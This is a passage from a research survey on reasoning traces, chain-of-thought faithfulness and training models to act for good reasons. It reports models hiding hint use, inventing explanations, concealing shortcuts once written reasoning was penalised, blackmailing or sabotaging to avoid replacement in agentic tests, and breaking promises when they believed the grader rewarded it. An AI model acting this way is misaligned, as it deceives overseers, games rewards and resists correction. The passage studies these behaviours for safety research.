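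In the control, each maze came with a correct path but with the trace from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes where each model found a correct path. The first three maze types have no loops, and the last two are more open and have loops.

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
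| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random-wall mazes, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random-wall mazes, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Training on traces helped a great deal, but correct traces were hardly ever better than swapped ones and often much worse. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They wrote out a search of a different maze, then gave the right path through the maze they had been asked to solve. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they trained an existing language model, Qwen3 8B, in the same ways.

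It is not clear why irrelevant traces help. The extra tokens may let the network do more internal computation, whatever the text contains, or learning to predict the traces may teach it something general about mazes. The advantage over correct traces could have a simpler cause. A model that has learned to ignore its own trace avoids the mistakes that a model relying on the trace makes when the trace is wrong. An experiment that mixed correct and irrelevant traces fits this idea. Accuracy fell when only a small share of the traces were swapped for irrelevant ones, but rose again as the share approached 100%. A model can learn to use traces that are always relevant or to ignore traces that never are, but a mixture makes both strategies unreliable.

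Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. The model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on mazes of that type, while the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Wang and colleagues' reward models changed similarly under outcome supervision.

Swapped traces could not replace correct ones on the parity problem, because the network learns which bits to combine from the step labels, and labels from another string would carry no information about that. The maze results therefore show that traces can raise accuracy regardless of their content, but this would not hold for every task.

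### Wrong solutions that teach more than right ones

Formal traces are very different from human reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of solutions in ordinary language by training smaller models on each set and testing them on new problems. People wrote the first set, which contained only correct solutions. A larger language model, Gemma-2-27B, wrote the other two, one of solutions that reached the right answer and one of solutions that reached the wrong answer.

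On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on the larger model's correct solutions and 40% after training on the larger model's wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39%, 58% and 59%, in the same order. On the competition problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 17%, 23% and 19%. It had also scored 17% before training, with four worked examples in its prompt, so training on human solutions gave no improvement over prompting.

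Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text from a similar model is closer to what the smaller model would write, so it is easier to learn from. At the start of training on the competition problems, the loss was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.58 on those from the larger model. To test this explanation, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without adding details. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, higher than with either set of model-written solutions. However, the paraphrases were only slightly easier for the smaller model to predict than the originals, so something else about the rewording may have helped.

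The other explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains many correct steps, while one with a right answer can be badly wrong. For example, one problem was to count the ways a student can choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The larger model listed three cases with three choices each and correctly answered 9. But its second and third cases repeated the combinations in the first, and it left out every combination with only one mathematics course. The researchers read ten solutions of each kind. Four of those with correct answers were fundamentally flawed, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems.

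Correctness still mattered when the solutions came from the same source. In Countdown, where the task is to reach a target number by combining given numbers, Gemma-2-2B reached 36% accuracy after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones. Chandra and colleagues also mixed correct solutions to the competition problems with absurd ones that used invented formulas. Accuracy fell from 23% to 18% when a quarter of the solutions were absurd, and to 8% when all of them were, below the untrained model's 12%. The absurd solutions also ended in wrong answers, so some of the harm could have come from the answers alone. In the maze experiments, every swapped trace led to a correct path, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

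A correct human solution may be poor material for rationale supervision simply because of how people write. The pupils in Chi and colleagues' study likewise learned from flawed explanations in their own words. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) avoids imitation. The model first attempts each problem without help. If every attempt fails, the next round of training shows it the first part of a reference solution. Later rounds show more if it keeps failing and less once it succeeds. The model uses this hint to write its own solution, and if the result beats its unaided attempts, it is trained to give that solution to the original problem without the hint.

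The benefit depends on how much the hint improves the chance of success. Suppose an unaided attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a hinted attempt 20% of the time. The chance of at least one success is then 15% in sixteen unaided attempts and 84.5% in eight unaided and eight hinted attempts. Phan and colleagues found that the method consistently outperformed reinforcement learning without hints. Human reasons here help the model find a solution, and the model need not reproduce them. But the reward still depends on the answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by luck through faulty steps can still be rewarded.

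A model trained to imitate reasoning steps may also reach its answer without using them. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, point out that a small model trained on a larger one's reasoning may link the question directly to the answer, so it can write sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer, or the reverse. They trained models to answer only after correct reasoning and to repair incorrect reasoning, and gave more weight to examples where the model could easily predict both the reasoning and the answer. With LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tests rose from 44.3% with ordinary imitation to 52.9%. They measured faithfulness by asking other language models whether the reasoning supported the answer, which tests whether the two agree but not whether the reasoning produced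 the answer.

### Are traces thoughts?

Current reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write long traces before answering. These traces often read like a person thinking aloud, but *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should stop treating them as thoughts. One of its examples is the "aha" that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, sometimes wrote in the middle of a solution. A person who says "aha" has usually just understood something, but after the model writes it, the next computation differs from the previous one only in having one more token in its input. The readable style also comes partly from training, because an earlier version mixed English and Chinese and DeepSeek added data and filtering to stop this.

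They add that the length of a trace is a poor guide to effort. In the maze experiments, the rank correlation between the length of the model's trace and the length of the A* search was 0.98 on mazes of the type the model had trained on, but 0.02 on mazes with random walls. If the model wrote longer traces because the problems were harder, the correlation should have held on those mazes too.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces improve performance, but argue that readers cannot assume the trace leads to the answer by any logic they would recognise. This is compatible with the parity results, in which the network needs the values in its written steps. A trace can help a network reach the answer and still mislead a reader, because its steps may not mean what they appear to mean. The parity network was readable because training had fixed the meaning of every step, and because it had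 no other practical way to reach the answer. A language model often has several other ways to reach the answer to an ordinary question.

Relying on a model's reasoning trace is therefore most justified when the model cannot solve the problem without one. Even then, the trace is reliable only for the part of the computation that has to pass through it. A shortcut that needs no intermediate results, such as copying an answer from the prompt, may not appear in the trace.

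### Hints that the trace leaves out

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether reasoning models' traces show when the models have used a shortcut. Its researchers added a hint to a question, such as a remark pointing to one of the answers, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint was mentioned in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. In the rest, the trace usually read like an ordinary argument for the answer, so it was plausible but did not fully explain why the model chose that answer.

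*Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to models with openly available weights and finds that how often they acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the model and the hint. Averaged over five kinds of hint, the rate ran from 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of hints about how a grader would mark the answer, but only 24.2% of hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The rate also depends on the method of averaging, since weighting every case equally, instead of every kind of hint, raises the figure for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 89.9%. Because of this variation, a single percentage is a weak summary of how openly a model reasons.

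Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a reasoning trace can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. A trace compresses a huge computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, and it can do so without being false. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints far more often when they were allowed longer outputs, in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

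Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate stage from the part that bypasses it. For example, a hint that points to answer C might lead a model to write arguments for C, and those arguments might then lead it to choose C. The researchers found that hints could work this way even when the trace didn't mention them. The written arguments would then be a cause of the answer.

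This correction is fair, but it answers only one of two questions. It offers some reassurance that the model used its written steps. A user deciding whether to trust the answer also needs to know about the hint, because without it the model would have argued for a different answer.

### Text inserted into the trace

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the traces of three reasoning models. They asked the models 50 questions that called for a list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and for which one item nearly always appeared. They then started the trace with a sentence, written as if by the model, saying that it should avoid that item. The sentence gave either an extreme reason (for Einstein, hatred of humans) or a plausible one (that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Afterwards,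 they asked the model why it had left Einstein out.

The table shows how often the expected item still appeared, and how often the model gave the inserted reason when asked.

| Model | Item appears: no insertion | Item appears: extreme | Item appears: plausible | Reason given: extreme | Reason given: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
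| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The drop in the first three columns shows that text in the trace can determine the answer. It doesn't show that the models' own reasoning usually does, because the inserted sentence was a direct instruction to omit one item, and few traces contain anything that direct.

The last two columns concern a different text, the explanation a model gives when asked. The models mostly invented respectable reasons, such as wanting to cover a wider range of fields. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment, and found that patterns of internal activity associated with deception and sycophancy were strong while the models wrote these explanations. That is some evidence of deception, but a model trained on human explanations could also be guessing at plausible reasons without aiming to deceive, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers probably were. In either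 case, the trace is a better guide to why the model left out Einstein than the explanation it gives when asked.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Penalizing the bad reasons that appear in a model's traces can make the traces less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, an October 2026 report from Google, describes a training run in which a penalty meant for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who monitored only the text would have thought the penalty was working. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

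The model could evidently take many of these shortcuts without writing about them, so training could lower the penalty by changing the text but not the behaviour. Rewarding approved reasoning carries the same risk. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

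## Can a model be taught to act well for the right reasons?

Scoring a model's written reasons can change what it writes without changing why it acts. This matters most when the model makes a moral decision, such as whether to help with a fraud. Philosophers have long asked how much motives matter when people do the right thing, and their answers suggest what to look for in a model.

### The honest shopkeeper

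Kant compared two honest shopkeepers. In the philosopher David Velleman's retelling, one gives correct change to attract more customers. The other would rather shortchange people but doesn't, solely because it is forbidden. Kant held that only the second shopkeeper's honesty has moral worth.

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) uses "moral worth" to mean how much praise or blame a person deserves for an action. The profit-seeking shopkeeper does the right thing only by accident. Arpaly argues that this would be true even if an invisible hand made the pursuit of profit always lead to right actions. In the same way, someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal only happens to be reading a good book. If Arpaly is right, even a perfect record of good behaviour would not show that a model had good motives.

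*Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023) describes two main views of moral worth. One is that an action has moral worth if the person does it because it is right. The other is that the person must do it because of the features that make it right, such as the harm it prevents. Arpaly and Markovits hold the second view. Markovits's *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010) adds that this view has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism. Our view of good motives may therefore affect which actions we think are right.

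The camps judge two of Arpaly's cases differently. Ron would like to kill Tamara, a fellow Jew, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing and believes that killing Jews is wrong. He is trying to do what is right, but Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but finds that he can't. On Arpaly's reading, Huckleberry deserves praise despite his terrible principles, because he has come to see Jim as a person and acts for that reason, without knowing that it is a good one. A model's stated principles could also be better or worse than whatever drives its decisions.

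Critics object that someone can act for the reasons that make an action right and still be right only by accident. For example, someone may tell the truth because the other person wants to know, which is usually a good reason. But if they would also tell the truth to a stranger who wanted to find and hurt a neighbour, they were lucky that the first case was harmless. *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions* (Coates, 2021) defends Arpaly's side by considering conditional reasons. Whichever side is right, one good decision for a good reason is weak evidence about a motive, and we need to know how the decision would change with the circumstances.

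### What would reveal a model's motive?

We can use these ideas without settling whether a model can deserve praise. Experimenters can look for a model's motive by changing one consideration at a time and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If a model refuses to help with fraud because of the harm, it should help with a similar but harmless request, and still refuse the fraudulent one when only irrelevant details change.

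In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025, a scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research, and varied the name of the AI in the story. The model behaved much better when the AI was named Claude than when it had another, randomly chosen name. An AI's name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so part of the model's good behaviour had an irrelevant cause.

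A second kind of test uses cases where the right action differs from the one that earns approval. The shopkeeper's motive becomes clear when honesty stops being profitable, and a model's might become clear when it believes that its grader rewards something its developers don't want.

Arpaly also thinks that people can act for the same good reason but care about it to different degrees, and that the more someone cares, the more it takes to stop them. A person who gives to charity only when they can reach their credit card from bed acts for a moral reason but doesn't care much. Researchers could test a model similarly by making it harder to act well and seeing when it stops.

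### Two explanations for liking cream cheese

Developers usually teach a model good conduct with demonstrations, which are examples of the behavior they want. As with other labels, many rules can fit the same demonstrations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to control which rule a model learns by first teaching it the reasons for that behavior. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. In model spec midtraining, the model trains on a large, varied set of artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, between its general training on text and its training on demonstrations.

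The experiment used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a set of conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy was first trained on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordable, accessible things, and the other on documents that attributed them to attachment to American culture. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations.

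The two copies generalised differently. The first consistently preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Models that had read the documents but were trained only on general conversations, without the cheese examples, showed the values less strongly, so both the reasons and the examples contributed.

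The two copies' documents had the same format and purpose but gave different reasons, so each copy serves as a wrong-rationale control for the other. The content of the reasons therefore mattered, but the test covers only a case where the example conversations were consistent with both explanations.

### Two per cent of the examples

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, added examples that did go against the explanation. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, which gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year and has further rules for ties. The other described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, each on 190 million tokens from a different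 set. They then trained both copies on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

On new assignments where the charter and profit conflicted, the copy that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy that had read about profit chose the cheaper option 92% of the time. This agrees with the cheese result, but in a much larger model. The researchers then replaced 164 of the training assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the first copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheaper option only 46% of the time.

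The switch is understandable. With those 164 examples included, "choose the cheapest crews" fits all of the first copy's training assignments, while "follow the charter" fits only 98% of them. A learner looking for one rule behind all the examples should prefer the first rule. The documents had apparently settled which rule the model learned when both fit the examples equally well, but they matter little once one rule fits better. This is a serious weakness in using documents to instil a motive, because real training data contain mistakes.

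In ordinary conversation, the altered model was hard to distinguish from the one that still followed the charter. It knew the charter's clauses about as well and endorsed the charter about as often. It was the reverse of Huckleberry, because it had good principles but ignored them in its decisions. As the researchers increased the sacrifice that the charter's choice required, the altered model followed the charter less and less, while the model trained on unaltered examples kept following it. By Arpaly's standard, whatever concern for the charter remained in the altered model was shallow.

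Replacing demonstrations with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a Gemma model that did not reason in writing, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on demonstrations, but by 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task. A version that did reason in writing often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheaper option anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

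These experiments mostly had one training run per condition, and the researchers acknowledge that AI companies may have more effective methods. But Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) found a similar gap between knowing and doing. Early versions of Gemini 3 Flash trained on documents about good traits became better at listing those traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

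### From conversations to agents

Cheese and trading crews are convenient because nobody has strong prior views about them. Li and colleagues also tried a more realistic problem, agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In these tests, the model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. To behave well, it must accept being replaced, even though it could prevent this by, for instance, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

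The spec for this experiment explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models trained first on documents about the spec and then on simple conversations of one question and one answer, none of which involved running an email account.

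The researchers compared this with a baseline modelled on deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024 that trains a model to reason about its developer's written policies before answering. Developers first collect answers from a model that has the policies in its prompt, then train on those answers and their reasoning with the policies removed from the prompt. The full method adds a second stage of reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues left out. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action.

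| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning (the deliberative alignment baseline) | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the result of using both. Midtraining also did better than the baseline when the conversations contained no written reasoning, so the models could benefit without a reasoning trace to imitate.

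Midtraining's advantage can disappear with enough data. Li and colleagues kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and increased the number of training conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. At small numbers, midtrained models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same performance. At large numbers, Qwen3-32B trained on conversations with written reasoning did as well as the midtrained version. However, both took almost no harmful actions by then, so the test could no longer distinguish them, and there was only one training run at each size. The conversations that closed the gap also contained reasoning about the spec, so the result doesn't show that reasons are unnecessary, only that models can learn them without the documents.

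Li and colleagues ran a better test of whether reasons matter by changing the spec itself. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first stated the rules without explanation. The second explained the values behind each rule. The third divided each rule into many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. They also matched the amount of training text. Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the short one.

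Explanations had a clearer advantage in reducing one kind of bad reasoning, in which a model reinterprets its safety policies to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. Qwen3-32B did it 6%, 2% and 0% of the time. A model can exploit a rule's wording when it has nothing else to go on, and an explanation of the rule's purpose gives it something to check its interpretation against. However, these figures measure the models' written reasoning, not their actions, which detailed subrules also improved.

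In an online discussion of *model spec midtraining*, one reader had a different worry, that a model that already understands what it is might learn from the documents only that its developers want it to display certain traits, and then pretend to have them. Li's team replied that midtraining normally happens before a model has learned to act as an assistant, but that the agentic tests had used models that were already assistants. The worry therefore applies most to the models that showed the largest safety gains.

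### Good actions and good deliberation

Kutasov and colleagues studied agentic misalignment in Anthropic's models. In tests of Claude 4, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their experiments put Claude Sonnet 4 in three scenarios where it could do harm by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios nearly the same as the test, in which it always declined to do harm. Harmful actions fell only to 15%. Next, they told the model that wrote the training answers to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty and avoid deception. They removed these instructions before training. The new answers were also refusals, but contained more discussion of ethics and values. Training on them reduced harmful actions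 to about 3%. The result was similar when every dataset was limited to 8,000 examples, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement.

The comparison changes the assistant's actions as well as its reasons, although it appears to change only the reasons. In one published example, the assistant says it will document the situation openly, make its disagreement clear and look for proper channels. An answer can decline to do harm without including any of these steps. The second set therefore contains more examples of what to do instead of causing harm, as well as better reasons for avoiding it.

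In one dataset, the assistant gave careful advice to users in ethically difficult situations, where they could get something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant faced no such temptation itself. Training on three million tokens of this advice reduced harmful actions to about 1%, as did training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The model trained on advice also scored best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

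Similarity to the test does not easily explain this result, since advising a person is very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone. The result suggests that the model had learned something general about how to weigh norms against goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did.

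### Better reasons or better answers?

It is less clear that the reasons in the advice caused the improvement. Claude first drafted each answer under instructions to follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Training on the advice without this rewriting left the rate of harmful actions at 19%, close to where it started.

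The first drafts were also advice about ethical dilemmas, written with the constitution in mind, so they presumably contained moral reasoning, but including reasons was evidently not enough. Rewriting may have supplied better reasons, but it may also have corrected bad recommendations or made the answers clearer and more thorough. The experiment didn't separate these changes, so it can't show which one mattered.

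To test whether the justifications matter, researchers could keep each rewritten recommendation but replace its justification with one of equal length and polish that supports it badly or concerns another case. If training on these answers worked just as well, the benefit would come from the recommendations or the style. Adding a version with no justifications would show whether bad ones make the results worse.

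A model may well learn the style of its training examples, because models learn patterns that nobody intended to teach. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to teach a model appropriate caution with examples of asking users to clarify unclear requests. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?"

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories narrate the AI's decisions, so they can show its reasons as well as its actions. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the text was about the test scenarios. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers are unsure what makes the stories work, and think any stories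 that portray AI as kind and ethical might be enough.

For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens describing AIs that choose well and explaining why they avoided the alternative. They trained another copy on the same amount of text about AIs that choose badly, and left this step out for a third. After further training in reasoning, the copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents.

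On most tests in conversation, however, the good and bad examples had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one that had read neither. On tests of agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making AI alignment more prominent, however the AIs in them behaved. The documents were fictional scenarios rather than explanations of the model's own principles, so the result doesn't refute the work on Claude. But it shows why comparing a model only with a copy that read no documents can't establish that good reasons produced a gain.

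Anthropic's researchers acknowledge other limits. They tested a finite set of scenarios, ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models, and don't fully understand why several of the methods work. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

After the model was trained on advice, its explanations in the blackmail test read like good moral reasoning. In one, it went through five options, including blackmail, which it rejected as manipulative and a violation of privacy. The researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning trace, so the only reasoning to examine is the explanation shown to the user. A model that declined because it expected approval could have written the same explanation.

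### Making stated principles match behaviour

A model's explanations of its conduct would be better evidence of its motives if they reliably predicted what it did. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B for this kind of consistency. They asked the model to describe how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and separately gave it a request of that type. A panel of language-model judges, each following a different ethical theory, scored whether the response complied with the stated rule. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the rule and the response.

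Training can make a model's explanations agree with its behaviour by changing either one. Changing only the explanations made Llama's stated rules much more informative about what it would refuse. Another language model used the rules to write new requests that they implied Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% afterwards. Changing only the behaviour reduced Llama's failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, but increased its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

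A model can easily be consistent with its stated principle without the principle being useful. Without extra constraints, the model often came to describe its principle in every situation as "be safe", which is so vague that almost any response agrees with it. A specific rule can be just as unhelpful morally. Pres and colleagues mention a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". If the model does follow this rule, an explanation that states it is accurate and useful to an auditor, but the model is still refusing for a bad reason.

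The stated rules may also have contributed little to the change in behaviour. When the judges scored responses without seeing any stated rule, the resulting model did slightly better on the test with newly written requests than the model trained to follow its own rules. Pres and colleagues suggest that the judges may already have had a usable idea of how the model should behave, and that a stated rule sometimes narrowed that idea too much.

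In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model to see whether its explanations and behaviour share a cause. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer to a question would change if they removed a hint. They determined the correct explanations by removing the hint and checking whether the answer changed, so the training targets were facts about the model rather than human-written reasons.

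During training, Guo and colleagues also kept the model's ordinary answers close to its earlier ones, but some changed anyway. When the correct explanations of its current and earlier behaviour differed, the model described its current behaviour 79% of the time, even though it had been trained only on explanations of its earlier behaviour. They then copied internal activity from one question to another. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. In a model trained without the constraint on its answers, the correlation was 0.53.

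After this training, the model's answer and explanation came largely from the same process, which is better evidence of faithfulness than a convincing explanation would be. But the reasons can still be bad, since a model that admits to following a hint is still following it. A developer who wants a model to have good motives would therefore need human rationales to specify what its reasons should be, as well as this training to reveal what they are.

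### What the model thinks its grader wants

Some bad motives would not show in ordinary behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, study models that do whatever they believe will be rewarded by the grader, the process that scores their outputs in training or testing. When the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that cares about what the developers want.

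The researchers therefore define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, and measure it by changing those beliefs. To change them, they train the model on thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, written as though a claim about what the grader rewards were true. The documents never describe how models respond, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Stating the claim in a prompt doesn't work well, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise that it is being tested.

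Changing one belief is still not enough. Suppose that the documents say the grader rewards a certain style of programming, and the model adopts it. The model may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. The researchers therefore give the grader and another party, such as the developer, opposite preferences. They train one copy of the model on these preferences and a second copy with the preferences swapped. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines the gap between the copies as

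R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where f is some behaviour, R is how often the model shows it, G is the grader and D is the other party. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They checked the measure on three models trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model had the same leaning and training had not fully removed it.

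Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on matters of style, such as quotation marks. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the developer, so reinforcement learning had not made the model more responsive to authority in general.

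In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a particular editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. In one condition, the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, they swapped the two preferences. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time in the first condition and 24% in the second, a gap of 16 percentage points. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time in the first and 9% in the second, a gap of 78 points.

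The late version could therefore look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed about its grader. Its 9% would be a good score on an ordinary honesty test, but would be little evidence that it valued honesty. This is close to a direct demonstration of the shopkeeper's motive in a model.

The result is limited to unreleased versions of one model, and the increase on programming style was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better or spent longer recalling them, though Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations and found none adequate. The documents may also have influenced behaviour in other ways. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, probably because they made the model think more about honesty.

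### Reasons or coverage?

Training on explanations can improve behaviour in new situations without giving a model better motives. A discussion of why blackmail is wrong also mentions privacy, coercion, oversight and alternatives to blackmail, so it covers more situations than a bare refusal does. Li and colleagues improved behaviour with subrules that gave no reasons. Kutasov and colleagues found a small but significant benefit from adding descriptions of software tools to training conversations, even though the model never needed the tools. These descriptions contain no moral reasons and only make training look more like the situations in which agents work.

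If explanations teach principles, a model should apply them even where it has seen no demonstrations. Baines and colleagues tested this with two clauses of the charter that appeared in the documents but never in the training assignments. GLM-4.5-Air followed these clauses 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. For a smaller Gemma model, the rates were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the demonstrated clauses almost perfectly. The documents helped even less with the other two when they described those clauses without worked examples. In a second experiment, with an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as their training on the other rules continued.

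This favours coverage, but the charter's clauses are largely arbitrary. Knowing that a voyage goes to the crew with the fewest voyages that year doesn't help anyone decide what to do about a tie. The reasons against blackmail, by contrast, also apply to sabotage and framing. The transfer from advice to agents remains the best evidence that a model can learn something general from moral reasoning. A rule learned that way may be all a developer needs for many purposes.

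Even so, a model that has learned a good general rule may not have a good motive. Broader training data can separate two motives only if they lead to different actions in some of the new cases, as a red square separates colour from shape. But "do what is right" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same action in every training case that the grader scores correctly, however varied the cases are. When the grader makes a mistake, training favours "do what the grader rewards". Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that expanding the training data would remove reward-seeking.

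Combining the two lines of research would give a more direct answer. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same good advice, one with sound justifications and the other with mismatched ones, then test each copy under opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. If the honesty of the copy trained on sound justifications depended less on those beliefs, that would be evidence that the justifications had changed its motive. If both copies behaved better on ordinary tests but still did whatever they believed the grader rewarded, the training would have taught them more about what good conduct looks like without giving them a different reason to choose it.

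## Does training on human judgements make a network's processing human-like, and should it?

The three senses of cognitive plausibility need separate tests, because a model can behave like a person while representing or processing its input differently. Researchers have trained networks on human judgements such as which parts of a photograph are important and which of two gambles to choose. The networks usually come to resemble people on whatever the training rewarded, but they don't always reach their answers the way people do.

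### People's maps of photographs

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 image networks with people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The human data came from two online games in which one player picks out the parts of a photograph that matter most for recognising the object, and a partner tries to name the object from those parts alone. The larger game, ClickMe, uses a network as the partner and produced maps of these parts for 196,499 photographs.

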